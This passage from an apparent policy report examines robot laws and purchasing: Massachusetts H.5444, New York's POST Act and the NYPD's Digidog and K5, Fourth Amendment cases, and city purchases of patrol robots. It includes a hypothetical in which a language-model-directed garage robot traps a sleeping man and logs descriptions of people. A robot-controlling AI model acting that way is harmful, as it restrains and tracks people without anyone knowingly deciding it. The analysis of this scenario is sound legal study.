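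Athol Daily News reported that police would need a warrant to use a drone on private property or for surveillance, but did not mention the limit. It also reported that Michael Day, the Judiciary Committee chairman who brought the bill to the floor, said police would need a warrant to send in a drone or robot wherever physical entry would require one. Mintz wrote that agencies must report on "their use of robotic systems". These descriptions fit the earlier drafts. *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), numbered H.1978, applied both the warrant and reporting duties to any robot. So did the Judiciary Committee's redraft, H.4637, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). The House Ways and Means Committee narrowed both duties in a new draft on May 19, 2026, one day before the vote. Its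 cover report gives no reason for the change.

| | H.1978 (January 2025) | H.4637 (October 2025) | H.5444 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots covered by the warrant and reporting duties | Any robot | Any robot | Only robots with a weapon or disrupter |
| Minimum sentence for an armed robot | 18 months, with no bar on suspending it | 18 months, mandatory | 18 months, mandatory |
| Role of "knowingly" | Needed for punishment | Needed for punishment | Needed for any violation |

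Losing the reporting duty does more harm than losing the warrant duty, because the public would have no other way under the bill to learn how often police use robots, or on whom. The Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant for most police entries into a home, including entries by robot. Without the state warrant duty, people lose a state-law right to sue, and to recover legal fees, when police use an unarmed robot without a required warrant. The remaining warrant clause, for armed robots, adds little because using one for surveillance is not a permitted police use and would already be a crime. It applies mostly to robots with disrupters.

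### Stalled in the Senate

Massachusetts legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to Athol Daily News. The last one before the current session, H.4832, died on December 31, 2024, according to BillTrack50's *MA H4832* (2024). In the current session, Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and a colleague filed H.1978, and Senator Michael Moore filed a companion, S.1208. The Judiciary Committee held a hearing on S.1208 on July 15, 2025, and sent it to the Senate Ways and Means Committee with a favorable report that September, according to the Legislature's history of the bill.

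H.5444 joined it there on May 21, 2026, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no action after that date. As of December 2026, therefore, only one chamber has passed the bill, and it is not law. Formal sessions were due to end on July 31, but Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules allow later ones for bills in conference committees, which reconcile House and Senate versions. H.5444 cannot use that exception on its own because the Senate has not passed a version. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

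The Senate could still pass the bill in an informal session, where one member's objection is enough to block it, or fold it into a larger bill. Otherwise it will die when the legislative session ends in early January. John Gaskey, the only House member to vote no, did not speak on the bill, and the House debate does not show what opponents might object to.

### Bills that spare the police and bills that target them

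California came closer to enacting a ban. In 2024 both chambers unanimously passed AB 2681, by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, which would have made it an infraction to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot with a weapon. Infractions in California carry a fine but no jail time, and the bill had no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 22. According to POLICE Magazine, he supported Weber's aim of sensible limits but wanted police to keep the option of using force by robot. He gave the example of an armed suspect barricaded in a building, whom police sometimes drive out with less-lethal force from a remotely operated robot. In July 2026 Mintz still cited the vetoed bill as California's example of such legislation, and there is no sign of a successor.

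Newsom would probably have vetoed H.5444 too, despite its police exceptions. Tear gas is a chemical irritant, so it counts as a weapon under the bill. Firing it into a house to force someone out does not destroy property, so the exceptions would not cover it, and a Massachusetts officer who did this with a robot would face at least 18 months in jail. Given how the press and lawyers described the bill, few of the 155 representatives who voted for it may have understood this.

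New York's bills mostly exempt the police. In 2024 the New York State Assembly announced a bill by Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney that would ban robots and drones mounted with weapons but allow "lifesaving uses by law enforcement". The sponsors were responding to online videos of robots with rifles and flamethrowers. The 2025 version, the Responsible Robotics Act, also exempts the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, told the magazine that the bill was an important step but did not do enough about police "robot surveillance". A Montana proposal would have covered local police as well.

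Older New York proposals restricted police use of robots. Senate Bill 6418, introduced in 2021, would have barred police from using armed robots, unarmed robots that could injure someone, and any robot for surveillance, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022). In New York City, two council members proposed barring the police department from using or threatening to use armed robots, and from using any robot in a way likely to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the city proposal as a model for other governments. S6418 would have prohibited most of what police patrol robots do, while the bills that followed it would not limit how many of these robots a department could use.

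Robot makers support the bills that make exceptions for police. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and several other companies, including Unitree and Agility Robotics, pledged in an open letter not to put weapons on their products, according to Mintz. Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for S.1208 in 2025. Their support makes commercial sense, since the companies sell unarmed robots and videos of robot dogs firing rifles frighten their customers' neighbors. It also suggests that they do not expect a ban to hold back the rest of the industry.

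### Threats that have not happened yet

Day argued that Massachusetts should not wait for a tragedy. He described a Tennessee man arrested in November 2024 while preparing to bomb an energy substation by drone, and an Arizona teenager sentenced to prison for planning to attack a Phoenix pride parade the same way. Police stopped both plots under existing law. A ban on possession would instead help when police find an armed drone in someone's garage and cannot prove what the owner planned to do with it.

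The arguments about police are different because officers already carry weapons lawfully. Besides the worry that distance makes force easier, the Policing Project warns that weapons can misfire and hit bystanders and that hackers can take over a system. It also makes an argument that should appeal to supporters of armed police robots. If departments experiment without rules and someone gets hurt, the backlash could make them lose armed robots altogether, along with unarmed robots that search collapsed buildings.

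Newsom's argument is strongest for less-lethal force against a barricaded gunman. A robot carrying tear gas will probably save lives on both sides if the alternative is sending in officers with rifles, but it adds unnecessary force if the alternative is waiting. A law can separate these cases by requiring an imminent threat to life and limiting the weapon to irritants. Neither AB 2681 nor H.5444 does this. Both treat a tear-gas launcher and a rifle alike, which gave Newsom, who sympathized with the aim, an easy reason to veto AB 2681.

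### Atlanta's ban on buying

Atlanta is considering a rule about purchases instead of use. City Councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology (H.A.L.T.) Act after the US defense secretary announced a command to speed up the military's adoption of drones, robots and AI. The act would stop the city from buying or accepting weaponized AI systems and autonomous weapons, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). The city has no plans to acquire either, but Bakhtiari thinks military technology will reach local police. She says the act would also rule out drones that fire Tasers, which an executive at Axon, the Taser's maker, has discussed as a future product.

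The word "accepting" matters because it covers donated robots, and US police departments got many of their bomb robots free from the military. A purchase ban is also easy to enforce, since a city auditor can check invoices and no one has to prove what an officer intended. But it would not have stopped the Dallas killing, because the police there already owned their robot and armed it in minutes with explosive and a book. If the ordinance covers only AI and autonomous weapons, as WSB-TV describes it, a robot that an officer drives with a joystick might fall outside it even with a gun attached. The ordinance also would not bind private firms, including the one whose robot dogs already patrol in Atlanta.

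The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that cities should buy no armed drones or robots, and that the law should also stop general-purpose machines from harming people, whether or not the force is deadly. It considers San Francisco's ban on deadly force too narrow. EFF has campaigned on this since 2021 and now considers it more urgent because manufacturers are changing their positions. The chief executive of Skydio, a leading seller of police drones, said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong" about limits on arming them. Guariglia (2026) made the case again on November 30 in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writing that people across the country are realizing that no law protects them from enforcement by armed police robots.

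By EFF's standard, H.5444 does well on weapons because it covers both drones and robots, bans sales as well as use, and counts less-lethal devices as weapons. It does worse on general-purpose robots because it covers threats, harassment and restraint but not other physical harm.

### Federal agents

In late August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a notice that it was considering buying four-legged robots. Caldwell (2026) reported in *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* that the notice did not commit ICE to a purchase. A later procurement listing showed that ICE planned to buy Boston Dynamics' Spot without competition for $1 million to $2 million, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots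 named 'Spot'* that ICE had a contract by September 29. The robots are meant to search places that could be dangerous to people, such as tunnels at the Mexican border.

These robots are unarmed and teleoperated, and ICE says they do not replace officers' judgment. If H.5444 passed and ICE then used one in Massachusetts to pin a man in a doorway, the bill would apply on paper. Its ban on restraint covers "any person", with or without government authority, and its federal exemption names the Department of Defense but not the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. The police exceptions would not help ICE because they cover only state and local agencies. By the same reading, an FBI bomb technician would have less freedom than one from the Boston police, which suggests that the drafters did not consider federal agents.

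In practice the state would probably lose. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and federal officers have long had immunity from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorizes. In the leading case, *In re Neagle* (1890), California arrested a deputy US marshal who had killed a man while protecting a Supreme Court justice. A lower federal court released him, and the Supreme Court upheld his release because he had acted within his federal duties and done no more than was necessary and proper. Under that last condition, an agent who used a robot to hurt someone for no operational reason could lose the immunity, but a federal judge would probably decide the question.

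Massachusetts has more power over the manufacturer. Boston Dynamics is a Massachusetts company, and H.5444 bans making and selling armed robots as well as using them. The bill lets defense companies arm robots for the Defense Department but has no equivalent exemption for sales to Homeland Security. A company that sold ICE an armed robot could therefore be prosecuted even if no federal agent was, though it would surely argue that the federal contract protected it.

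Of these rules, only the seller's terms already apply to ICE's robots. Boston Dynamics prohibits arming them, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026), and requires US law enforcement customers to publish a policy on the robot's use before they start using it. This publication requirement is stricter than anything H.5444 requires of police with unarmed robots. But the company did not answer questions about what it does when a customer breaks its terms, and its 2022 letter promised only to review customers' plans "when possible". A person who faces the robot in a doorway also cannot enforce the contract, because they did not sign it.

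### Who knew about the man in the garage

The robot in the garage example has no weapon, so the ban on armed robots does not apply to it. The ban on threats, harassment and restraint could apply to the way the robot ordered the sleeping man out and blocked the stairs, even though the city has hired a private firm.

The order to leave is not a threat to commit a crime, and a warning that the firm will call the police would not be one either, but "Leave or I'll run you over" would be. A scripted robot would play that line only if someone had recorded it, while a language model told to be firm with trespassers could produce it on its own. Criminal harassment in Massachusetts requires a malicious pattern of acts over time, so one night is not enough. Restraint is the man's best claim, but the bill does not define it, and a court might decide that blocking one exit does not physically restrain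 someone who can walk down the car ramp. The analysis that follows assumes that the robot blocked the only way out.

The prosecutor must then show that somebody *knowingly used* the robot to restrain him. The US Supreme Court held in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) that courts ordinarily apply "knowingly" to everything that follows it in a criminal statute. Massachusetts judges interpret their own statutes, but if they read this one the same way, someone would have to know that the robot was restraining a person, not just that the firm was using a robot.

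If the robot is teleoperated, that person is easy to find. The employee who drove the robot may say she meant only to make the man leave, but the video shows what she could see.

If the robot is scripted, the engineer and the garage manager set it to wait near anyone who stayed still. They did not know that it would stop in front of the stairs, so the first incident is probably not a crime. Once a customer complains, they know what the rule does. If they leave it unchanged and the robot traps someone else, a prosecutor has a reasonable case.

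With a model-directed robot, the people responsible may never gain that knowledge. The state cannot charge the language model, and the supervisor may not have been watching. The people who wrote the instructions knew, at most, that the model sometimes makes bad choices. Suppose their tests had shown that it blocked someone's exit once in every 2,000 encounters. They would have known that it would eventually trap somebody, but not whom or when, and courts have not settled whether such statistical knowledge is enough. A complaint about one incident does not help much, because there is no written rule to correct and the model may do something else the next night.

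This gives a firm a reason to learn as little as possible. A firm creates evidence of what it knew if it tests its model on thousands of scenes and keeps the logs, or if its supervisor watches live and lets the robot stay where it is. A firm that does neither can truthfully say that nobody knew. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when someone suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it, which is hard to prove against a company that never bought a testing program.

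The man's own lawsuit would have been stronger under the earlier drafts, H.1978 and H.4637. They made it unlawful to use a robot to restrain someone, and only the criminal punishment depended on doing so knowingly. Since anyone could sue over a violation, the man could have argued that he needed to prove only the restraint. H.5444 moved "knowingly" into the definition of the offense, so he would now have to prove knowledge too. The change may have been meant only to tidy the wording, but it hurts plaintiffs most when a model controls the robot. The ban on armed robots doesn't have this weakness, because the owner only has to know that the robot carries a weapon, regardless of who or what decides when to use it.

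The Senate could restore the old wording for lawsuits and keep "knowingly" for prison sentences. The secretary of public safety could also do part of this without a change to the bill, which directs the secretary to write regulations to administer the law and lets people sue over a breach of them. A regulation that required operators to keep robots clear of exits and save the image and the model's reply whenever a robot gives someone an order could give the man a claim that did not depend on what anyone knew. A security firm would probably challenge it in court, since the bill's clearest instruction to the secretary concerns police use of armed robots.

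## New York City: surveillance disclosure and the subway robot

H.5444 would not make Massachusetts police report what they film with unarmed robots. New York City has a law about police surveillance equipment, and in 2023 its police department's use of two robots raised questions about the law's limits. The robots were a Spot known as Digidog and a Knightscope K5 that patrolled the Times Square subway station.

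### Digidog leaves and comes back with a K5

The NYPD leased its first Spot under a September 2020 agreement and sent it out three times in 2021. New Yorkers objected to the cost, feared for civil liberties and saw the robot as a sign of how aggressively police treat poor neighborhoods. Mayor Bill de Blasio's office called it "creepy, alienating" and said it "sends the wrong message to New Yorkers", and the department retired it in April 2021. The fullest public record of what followed is *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), from the New York City Department of Investigation, whose inspector general's office audits the police.

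Eric Adams, the next mayor, announced two new Digidogs and a K5 on April 11, 2023. This time the police department had bought the Digidogs. Each had a thermal camera and an arm that could open doors. The department also bought a gas detector and a laser scanner that maps a room in three dimensions. That year the fire department used a Digidog at a collapsed parking garage in Manhattan, and the police used one inside a residence.

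The K5 began work at Times Square on September 22, 2023. Adams described a two-month trial from midnight to 6 a.m., with an officer beside the robot at all times. The K5 would stay off the platforms and use no facial recognition, and riders could press a button on it to reach a live person. He also said it would not record audio. But the NYPD's published policy stated that the department kept the K5's video and audio for 30 days, and the inspector general found the policy accurate on this point.

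Adams liked to point out that the K5 cost $9 an hour and needed no bathroom breaks, according to *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*, a commentary published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. That price did not include the officer who walked beside it. By the end of February 2024 the trial was over, and the K5 reportedly ended up in a vacant shop inside the station. The department told the inspector general that it had no plans to use the robot again.

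As of 2026, the NYPD's policy is to use its ground robots only in emergencies, not on patrol. Hoodline (2026) reported that in April the City Council was considering a bill to ban arming police robots or using them in ways likely to injure people.

### What the police must publish

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act dates from 2020. It covers any equipment or software that can collect, keep, process or share video, audio, location, thermal, biometric or similar information, if the NYPD operates it or directs its operation. A robot with a camera qualifies. The Act works in steps:

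1. At least 90 days before using a new surveillance technology, the police post a draft "impact and use policy" on their website.
2. Anyone may send comments to the police commissioner for 45 days.
3. The commissioner considers the comments and posts a final policy within another 45 days, with copies to the mayor and the speaker of the City Council.
4. If the police later enhance the technology, or use it in a way they had not disclosed, they publish an addendum. The public gets no comment period.
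5. The Department of Investigation audits the policies every year.

Each policy must describe what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data and who outside the department can see it. It must also cover training, internal audits, safety and possible effects on groups that the city's human rights law protects.

Nobody votes on the policy, and the Act sets no penalty for a poor one. The commissioner who wants the equipment also weighs the objections to it and may publish the draft unchanged. De Blasio's office ended the first Digidog program because of protests and did not need the Act to do so. Such disclosure can help only people who are ready to put pressure on a mayor.

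### A robot as an "enhancement"

The police posted no new policy for either robot in 2023. A spokesperson told City & State (2023) that addenda were enough and the 90-day period did not apply, because the technologies announced that day were "enhancements" of cameras and GPS devices already in use. The K5 got an addendum to the policy on "situational awareness cameras", portable cameras that officers use to look into a dangerous place before they enter. Digidog, a 70-pound walking robot with an arm, got nothing new because the 2021 version of the same policy already mentioned it.

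The Legal Aid Society complained to the inspector general that both robots needed new policies and public comment, and the Harvard commentary made the same argument about the K5. The inspector general agreed only about Digidog. The office said Digidog should have had its own policy since 2021, because it can walk into places a pole cannot reach, and the arm on the new model lets officers move an object and photograph what was behind it. The office said the K5 needed only an addendum, since existing policies already covered its cameras and thermal sensor.

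Oddly, the joystick-operated robot needed its own policy but the self-driving one did not. The inspector general had compared what information each machine could collect, a fair reading of a law about collecting information. But people react differently to a camera that rolls toward them than to one on the ceiling, and the addendum gave them no chance to comment on that difference.

The published policies were also unreliable. The department repeated its stock sentence that there were no known health or safety issues, although a K5 had injured a toddler at a shopping center in 2016. Boston Dynamics tells users to keep people at least two meters from Spot and not to use it in homes, but the department had published neither warning. An internal guide prohibited putting weapons on Digidog, but the public policy omitted this restriction, which would have reassured people.

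The inspector general could not establish whether officers had followed the K5's policy. The office asked for records of the trial and received one document, a deployment plan dated two weeks after the robot started work. That plan conflicted with the policy, which required officers to request each use of a situational awareness camera and get a supervisor's approval. The plan let the K5 patrol every night once the chief of transit had approved its route. Because the K5 followed a fixed route in one station, it should have been about the easiest robot program to audit.

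The police rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations in 2022. They accepted five of the seven in the 2024 report and rejected two, according to the New York City Department of Investigation.

### The 2025 amendments

The City Council responded with three bills in April 2025 (New York City Council, *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency*, 2025). One lets the Department of Investigation demand an itemized list of the NYPD's surveillance technologies. Another requires a public policy on facial recognition and regular audits of its use. The third, *Local Law 56* (New York City Council, 2025), changes what counts as a new technology and became law without the mayor's signature.

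Surveillance technologies are now distinct if "they differ in function". The Council's examples list "cameras attached to autonomous robots" separately from fixed cameras, drones and cameras with facial recognition. The police must name the manufacturer and product in most cases, name every outside body with access to the data, search for known physical hazards, and consider how the technology itself might affect protected groups. Previously they had to consider only how the written policy might affect those groups, a requirement that was nearly meaningless.

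| What the police do | What they must publish | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Start using a new and distinct technology | A new policy, at least 90 days before use | 45 days |
| Adopt a new product with the same function as an old one | An update to the existing policy | None |
| Enhance a technology or use it in an undisclosed way | An addendum | None |
| Install a routine update that does not materially change what it can do | Nothing | None |

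The police had 270 days to bring their old policies into line. On February 4, 2026, they moved the robots from the camera policy into three separate policies, covering tactical robots such as Digidog, small robots that officers throw into buildings, and underwater robots. NYPD's *POST Act*, the department's index of policies, describes these as "de-grouped" and lists no comment period for them. The tactical policy is much better than the one it replaced. It rules out weapons and warns that the robots can fall or pinch fingers.

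The index has no policy for a self-driving patrol robot. If the NYPD wanted another K5, it would probably have to post a draft policy and wait 90 days, which it avoided doing in 2023.

It is less certain that anyone would check the final policy. Hoodline (2026) reported that the inspector general, Jeanene Barrett, left in December 2025, and calculated that her office would have about one investigator for every 2,400 officers even after filling its vacancies. In May 2026 the Department of Investigation said it had held off naming a successor until it had its own new commissioner (Sussman, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight*).

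### Cities that hold a vote

Surveillance ordinances in Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco require elected officials to vote on a technology, as California's AB 481 does for military equipment. Needing those votes gives police departments a reason to explain themselves. *Above the Law* (2021) found that the NYPD disclosed far less than departments under other cities' surveillance laws, though its comparison predates the 2025 amendments.

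In New York, the only consequence the police faced for calling the K5 an enhancement was an unfavorable audit a year later. If they had needed the city council's approval, they would have had to defend that label to people who could reject it. But council votes have limits. San Francisco voters weakened their ordinance in March 2024 by passing a measure that lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy. A council can also accept a grant without asking what the robot it pays for will record. Seattle's council approved the federal grant money that the city's bomb squad spent on a $360,000 Spot, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026).

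New York's rules also have an advantage over a single vote, because they require the police to publish specific facts and keep them up to date. A city could require both disclosure and a council vote on the published policy.

### What the Constitution lets police watch

The Fourth Amendment limits what police may watch even where no city law does. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, so most disputes are about whether a search took place. Police have conducted a search if they intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The amendment normally doesn't protect what a person exposes to public view, so an officer or a camera may watch someone cross a station concourse.

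In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a hidden radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on public roads. Lower courts have extended this reasoning considerably. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the police's use of cameras on utility poles to watch a man's home for about 18 months without a warrant.

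The Supreme Court limited police access to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the Court's reasoning that people keep some constitutional privacy when they go out in public. Two features of the records persuaded the justices. A phone goes everywhere its owner goes, including into homes and doctors' offices. And because the phone company keeps records on everyone, police can retrace the movements of a person whom nobody suspected when the records were made.

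Three years later, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied *Carpenter* to cameras in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contractor had flown planes over Baltimore for the police, photographing about 90 percent of the city every second during daylight and storing the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, then use street cameras and license-plate readers to identify the person. By 8 votes to 7, the judges held that police needed a warrant to use the images this way, even though all of the movements had taken place outdoors in public view. The decision does not bind courts in New York, which is in another circuit.

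On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 meters of the bank. They received data on 19 phones, then narrowed the list to nine and tracked those over two hours. Finally, they obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected any exemption for short periods, partly because the police were choosing their two hours from an archive of everybody's movements. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

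### When a robot is tracking someone

Under these precedents, the Times Square K5 was probably not conducting a search. It worked much like a ceiling camera that moved, rolling along one passageway for six hours a night, and its footage could show that someone had walked past but not where that person went next.

The robot would come closer to tracking if it followed one person, though an officer may also follow someone on foot for a while, and courts have not treated that as a search. The stronger constitutional objection is to stored footage that police can search by person. Suppose a city runs 50 robots in its stations and garages, keeps the video for months, and can look up where a particular woman was on every night in March. Police could do this without having suspected her in advance, whereas no team of detectives could have followed everyone in case she later became of interest. Judges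 raised these concerns in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case.

License plates are the easiest way to do this, because a plate identifies a car without guesswork. A K5 can read 1,200 plates a minute, according to *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts found that four plate readers at two bridges did not reveal enough about a driver to count as a search, but it warned that a large enough network could. By that reasoning, the number and placement of the robots matter more than how sophisticated each one is.

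*Chatrie* gives only limited help to a person challenging such a network. A city could no longer defend itself by saying it had looked at just two hours of the archive. But it could still argue that robots see only places open to the public, and Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because people carry phones into private places. Google's records were also something like a user's own diary, whereas a robot's footage belongs to whoever runs the robot. The Baltimore decision is a closer precedent, but it was decided by a single vote.

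### The model's description of the sleeping man

In the garage example, the robot films a customer asleep near the stairs at 2 a.m. Recording him once in a public garage is not a search, whether a person, a script or a language model directs the robot.

The POST Act would not help him either, even in New York. It applies only to technology that the police department operates or directs, and here the city hired a private firm. The police could ask the firm for the video the next morning without bringing the robot under the Act. The amended Act requires the department to account for data it gives to others, but not for data it receives.

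Suppose instead that the police run the robot. If it is teleoperated, an officer sees the man, but there may be no record of him unless the department keeps the video. A scripted robot might log that a person stayed still for five minutes in one place. The model-directed robot writes a sentence, "man camping near stairwell", and could easily add his gray coat and his shopping bag. It could do this for everyone it passes, every night. An officer could then search the descriptions for a man in a gray coat and get a list of the places where he had slept, without using facial recognition. The list would contain errors, since many men own gray coats, and it would repeat the model's mistake about camping. It would also record one person's movements, which is what the Baltimore judges objected to.

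Under its tactical robot policy, the NYPD does not keep "any video imagery, acoustic data, or sensor data" from the robots. A written description of the footage is arguably none of these, so the department could delete the video, keep the description for years and still claim to be following its policy.

Cahn, the privacy advocate, raised a similar problem in 2023. The K5 did not use facial recognition, but no binding rule stopped the police from later running its footage through facial recognition software. Facial recognition now has its own policy and audits under the 2025 amendments. The Council created no comparable rules for software that describes people in words, though such software can pick out the same person by their coat and bag.

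The amended Act probably covers the model, since it applies to software that processes video. It is less clear which row of the table applies. The best reading is that a camera whose software describes or flags people has a different function from an ordinary camera, just as a camera with facial recognition does, and so needs a new policy and a comment period. But the police make the first decision, and in 2023 they chose "enhancement". They might also call the model a routine update, since a vendor could add it overnight to robots already in service. That exemption applies only if the update leaves surveillance capabilities materially unchanged, and a robot that starts writing notes about people has gained a capability. An auditor might not discover a misclassification for a year.

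The department has already made its promises about AI less clear. Its draft camera policy stated that the cameras did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The final version, the NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026), omits that sentence because a public comment pointed out that the terms have no standard industry definition. The department deleted the same sentence from its drone policy, the NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), for the same reason. The camera policy still rules out "video analytics", which in ordinary usage would include a model that describes what a camera sees, but the department does not define that term either. The department's tactical robot policy prohibits facial recognition and other biometric measurement but does not restrict video analytics.

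The police could fix this without defining artificial intelligence. They could state whether any software describes, sorts or flags people in the footage, what text it produces, how long they keep that text, and whether an officer checks it before anyone acts on it. If the software uses a language model on an outside company's servers, the 2025 amendments already require the department to name the company and describe the data it receives.

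The duty to publish rules of use is less suited to robots directed by AI models. If the police published a scripted robot's five-minute trigger, readers would know exactly whom the robot would approach, but they would learn little about whom a model will single out from its instruction to keep the garage safe. They would learn more from test results, such as how often the model mistakes paying customers for trespassers, and whether it does so more often when they are Black or look poor. The amended Act requires the police to address possible unequal effects of a technology, but not to test for them. In the tactical robot policy, the department met the requirement by writing that it "does not believe" the robots have such effects, without giving figures.

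## Dublin, Huntington Park and Los Angeles: how cities buy patrol robots

Most American cities have no law like New York's POST Act. In those cities, people outside the police department may consider a patrol robot only when the city is buying it, and the contract may be the only document that limits what the robot does.

### Ten months in a Dublin garage

Dublin, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus, planned to pay $238,440 for two K5 robots over two years, according to Fox News columnist Kurt Knutsson. One would patrol the Rock Cress Parking Garage near a public library, and the other Riverside Crossing Park. In May 2025 police leaders described the plan to the Chief's Advisory Committee, a panel of residents. According to the committee's minutes, the robots would follow a "prescribed cycle of operation" and could not go to other parks because they were tied to their docking stations. This report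 classifies such robots as scripted. They also had a button that connected people to emergency dispatchers.

Dublin officials gave different accounts of when the robots would patrol. The chief told the committee that they would be docked at night and perhaps in bad weather, while a City of Dublin podcast said they would patrol around the clock. A buyer should settle the hours before signing, since a robot that is docked at night costs far more per hour of patrol.

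The garage robot, which the city named DubBot, started work on July 25, 2025. In January 2026 a committee member asked for figures and success stories. According to the minutes, Deputy Chief Greg Lattanzi replied that the department would share its findings after an evaluation, and that engagement with the robot had been limited while staff worked through problems with the new technology. On May 12 the city ended the program and sent the robot back. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported that the robot had identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. A city spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs".

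The second robot never went into service. Knutsson attributes this to development needs and infrastructure limits at the park, which the city could have checked before it paid. Dublin paid $128,080 for the first year of both robots and expected a $60,532 refund from Knightscope, so the program cost $67,548, or about $232 for each day DubBot was in the garage. The expected refund was slightly less than one robot's annual fee ($64,040, half the first-year payment), so Dublin paid more than a full year's fee for a robot it used for less than ten months.

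Knutsson said the city collected no other performance figures because the pilot was meant to test the robot before any expansion. But a buyer needs figures most during a test. The figures Dublin had revealed little about whether the robot deterred crime, because zero arrests could mean either that DubBot frightened off every thief or that it did nothing. The city could have counted how often people pressed the emergency button, how quickly a dispatcher answered, how many hours the robot spent patrolling and how often detectives asked for its video.

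Dublin keeps better records of its license-plate readers than of its patrol robot. City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* reports more than 130 "documented investigative successes" since summer 2024, and says that officers must record a reason for each search and that the department audits the system monthly. The police decide what counts as a success, so the total is not an independent measure, but it does show that the department could keep a count.

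Dublin's crime statistics don't show whether its patrol robot, DubBot, reduced theft. Thefts from vehicles fell from 210 in 2023 to 146 in 2024, before the city had the robot, and to 89 in 2025. DubBot covered only one garage, for the last five months of 2025. The city also installed gate arms and mirrors at that garage, which are still in place.

### Huntington Park's lease without bids

Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, agreed in November 2018 to lease a K5 for three years for $240,000. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, which summarizes documents that the technology site OneZero obtained through a public records request, the robot could compare faces and license plates with police databases of persons of interest and alert officers to a match. It also picked up signals from nearby wireless devices, and a company slideshow described how to track people by their device's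 MAC address, a hardware identifier. The robot saved its data for two weeks, during which police could view it in an app or download it.

Knightscope did not have to compete for the lease. According to MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?*, the justification was that the company was the "sole source" of the K5. But every manufacturer is the only source of its own model, so a city that asks for a K5 will always find one supplier. If it asked for fewer thefts in a park instead, it might hear from guard companies, camera installers and other robot makers. A sole-source exception makes sense when only one product can do a job, so a purchasing officer should insist on a description of the job first.

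Competition would also have helped Huntington Park negotiate the price. Knightscope's order form lists $99,600 for one machine, including $6,000 a year for an "Interactions Package" and $7,200 for an "After-Hours Package". A $27,600 discount brought the total to $72,000. A seller that can take more than a quarter off has room to negotiate, but a city with no other offer has little leverage.

Other cities have avoided bidding in a more defensible way, through cooperative purchasing, in which one public agency runs a competition and other governments buy on the resulting contract. Knightscope had such a contract through a purchasing organization called OMNIA Partners. A council file in Mission, Texas, included OMNIA Partners' *Contract Documents*, a page that offers the original request for proposals, the company's response and the evaluation. This saves small cities work, and someone has still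 compared offers. However, the evaluators judged the product as it was at the time, so their evaluation would not cover a language model that the company added later.

### San Antonio and Salem

San Antonio's airport gave its K5 the narrow job of responding to door alarms. The Guardian's Maya Yang reported that the city council voted 7 to 3 to approve a one-year rental for $21,000, and that Knightscope describes the K5 as intended for outdoor use. The airport tried the robot for a month in 2024. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot struggled with badge scanning, communication and navigation, and did not respond efficiently to alarms. Airport leaders then decided against the lease.

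The airport's purchase was the best run of the group, although the robot failed. One month was enough to judge it because the airport could see whether the robot reached the door. Dublin had no such test for its goal of deterring crime, and it was still evaluating its robot six months after launch.

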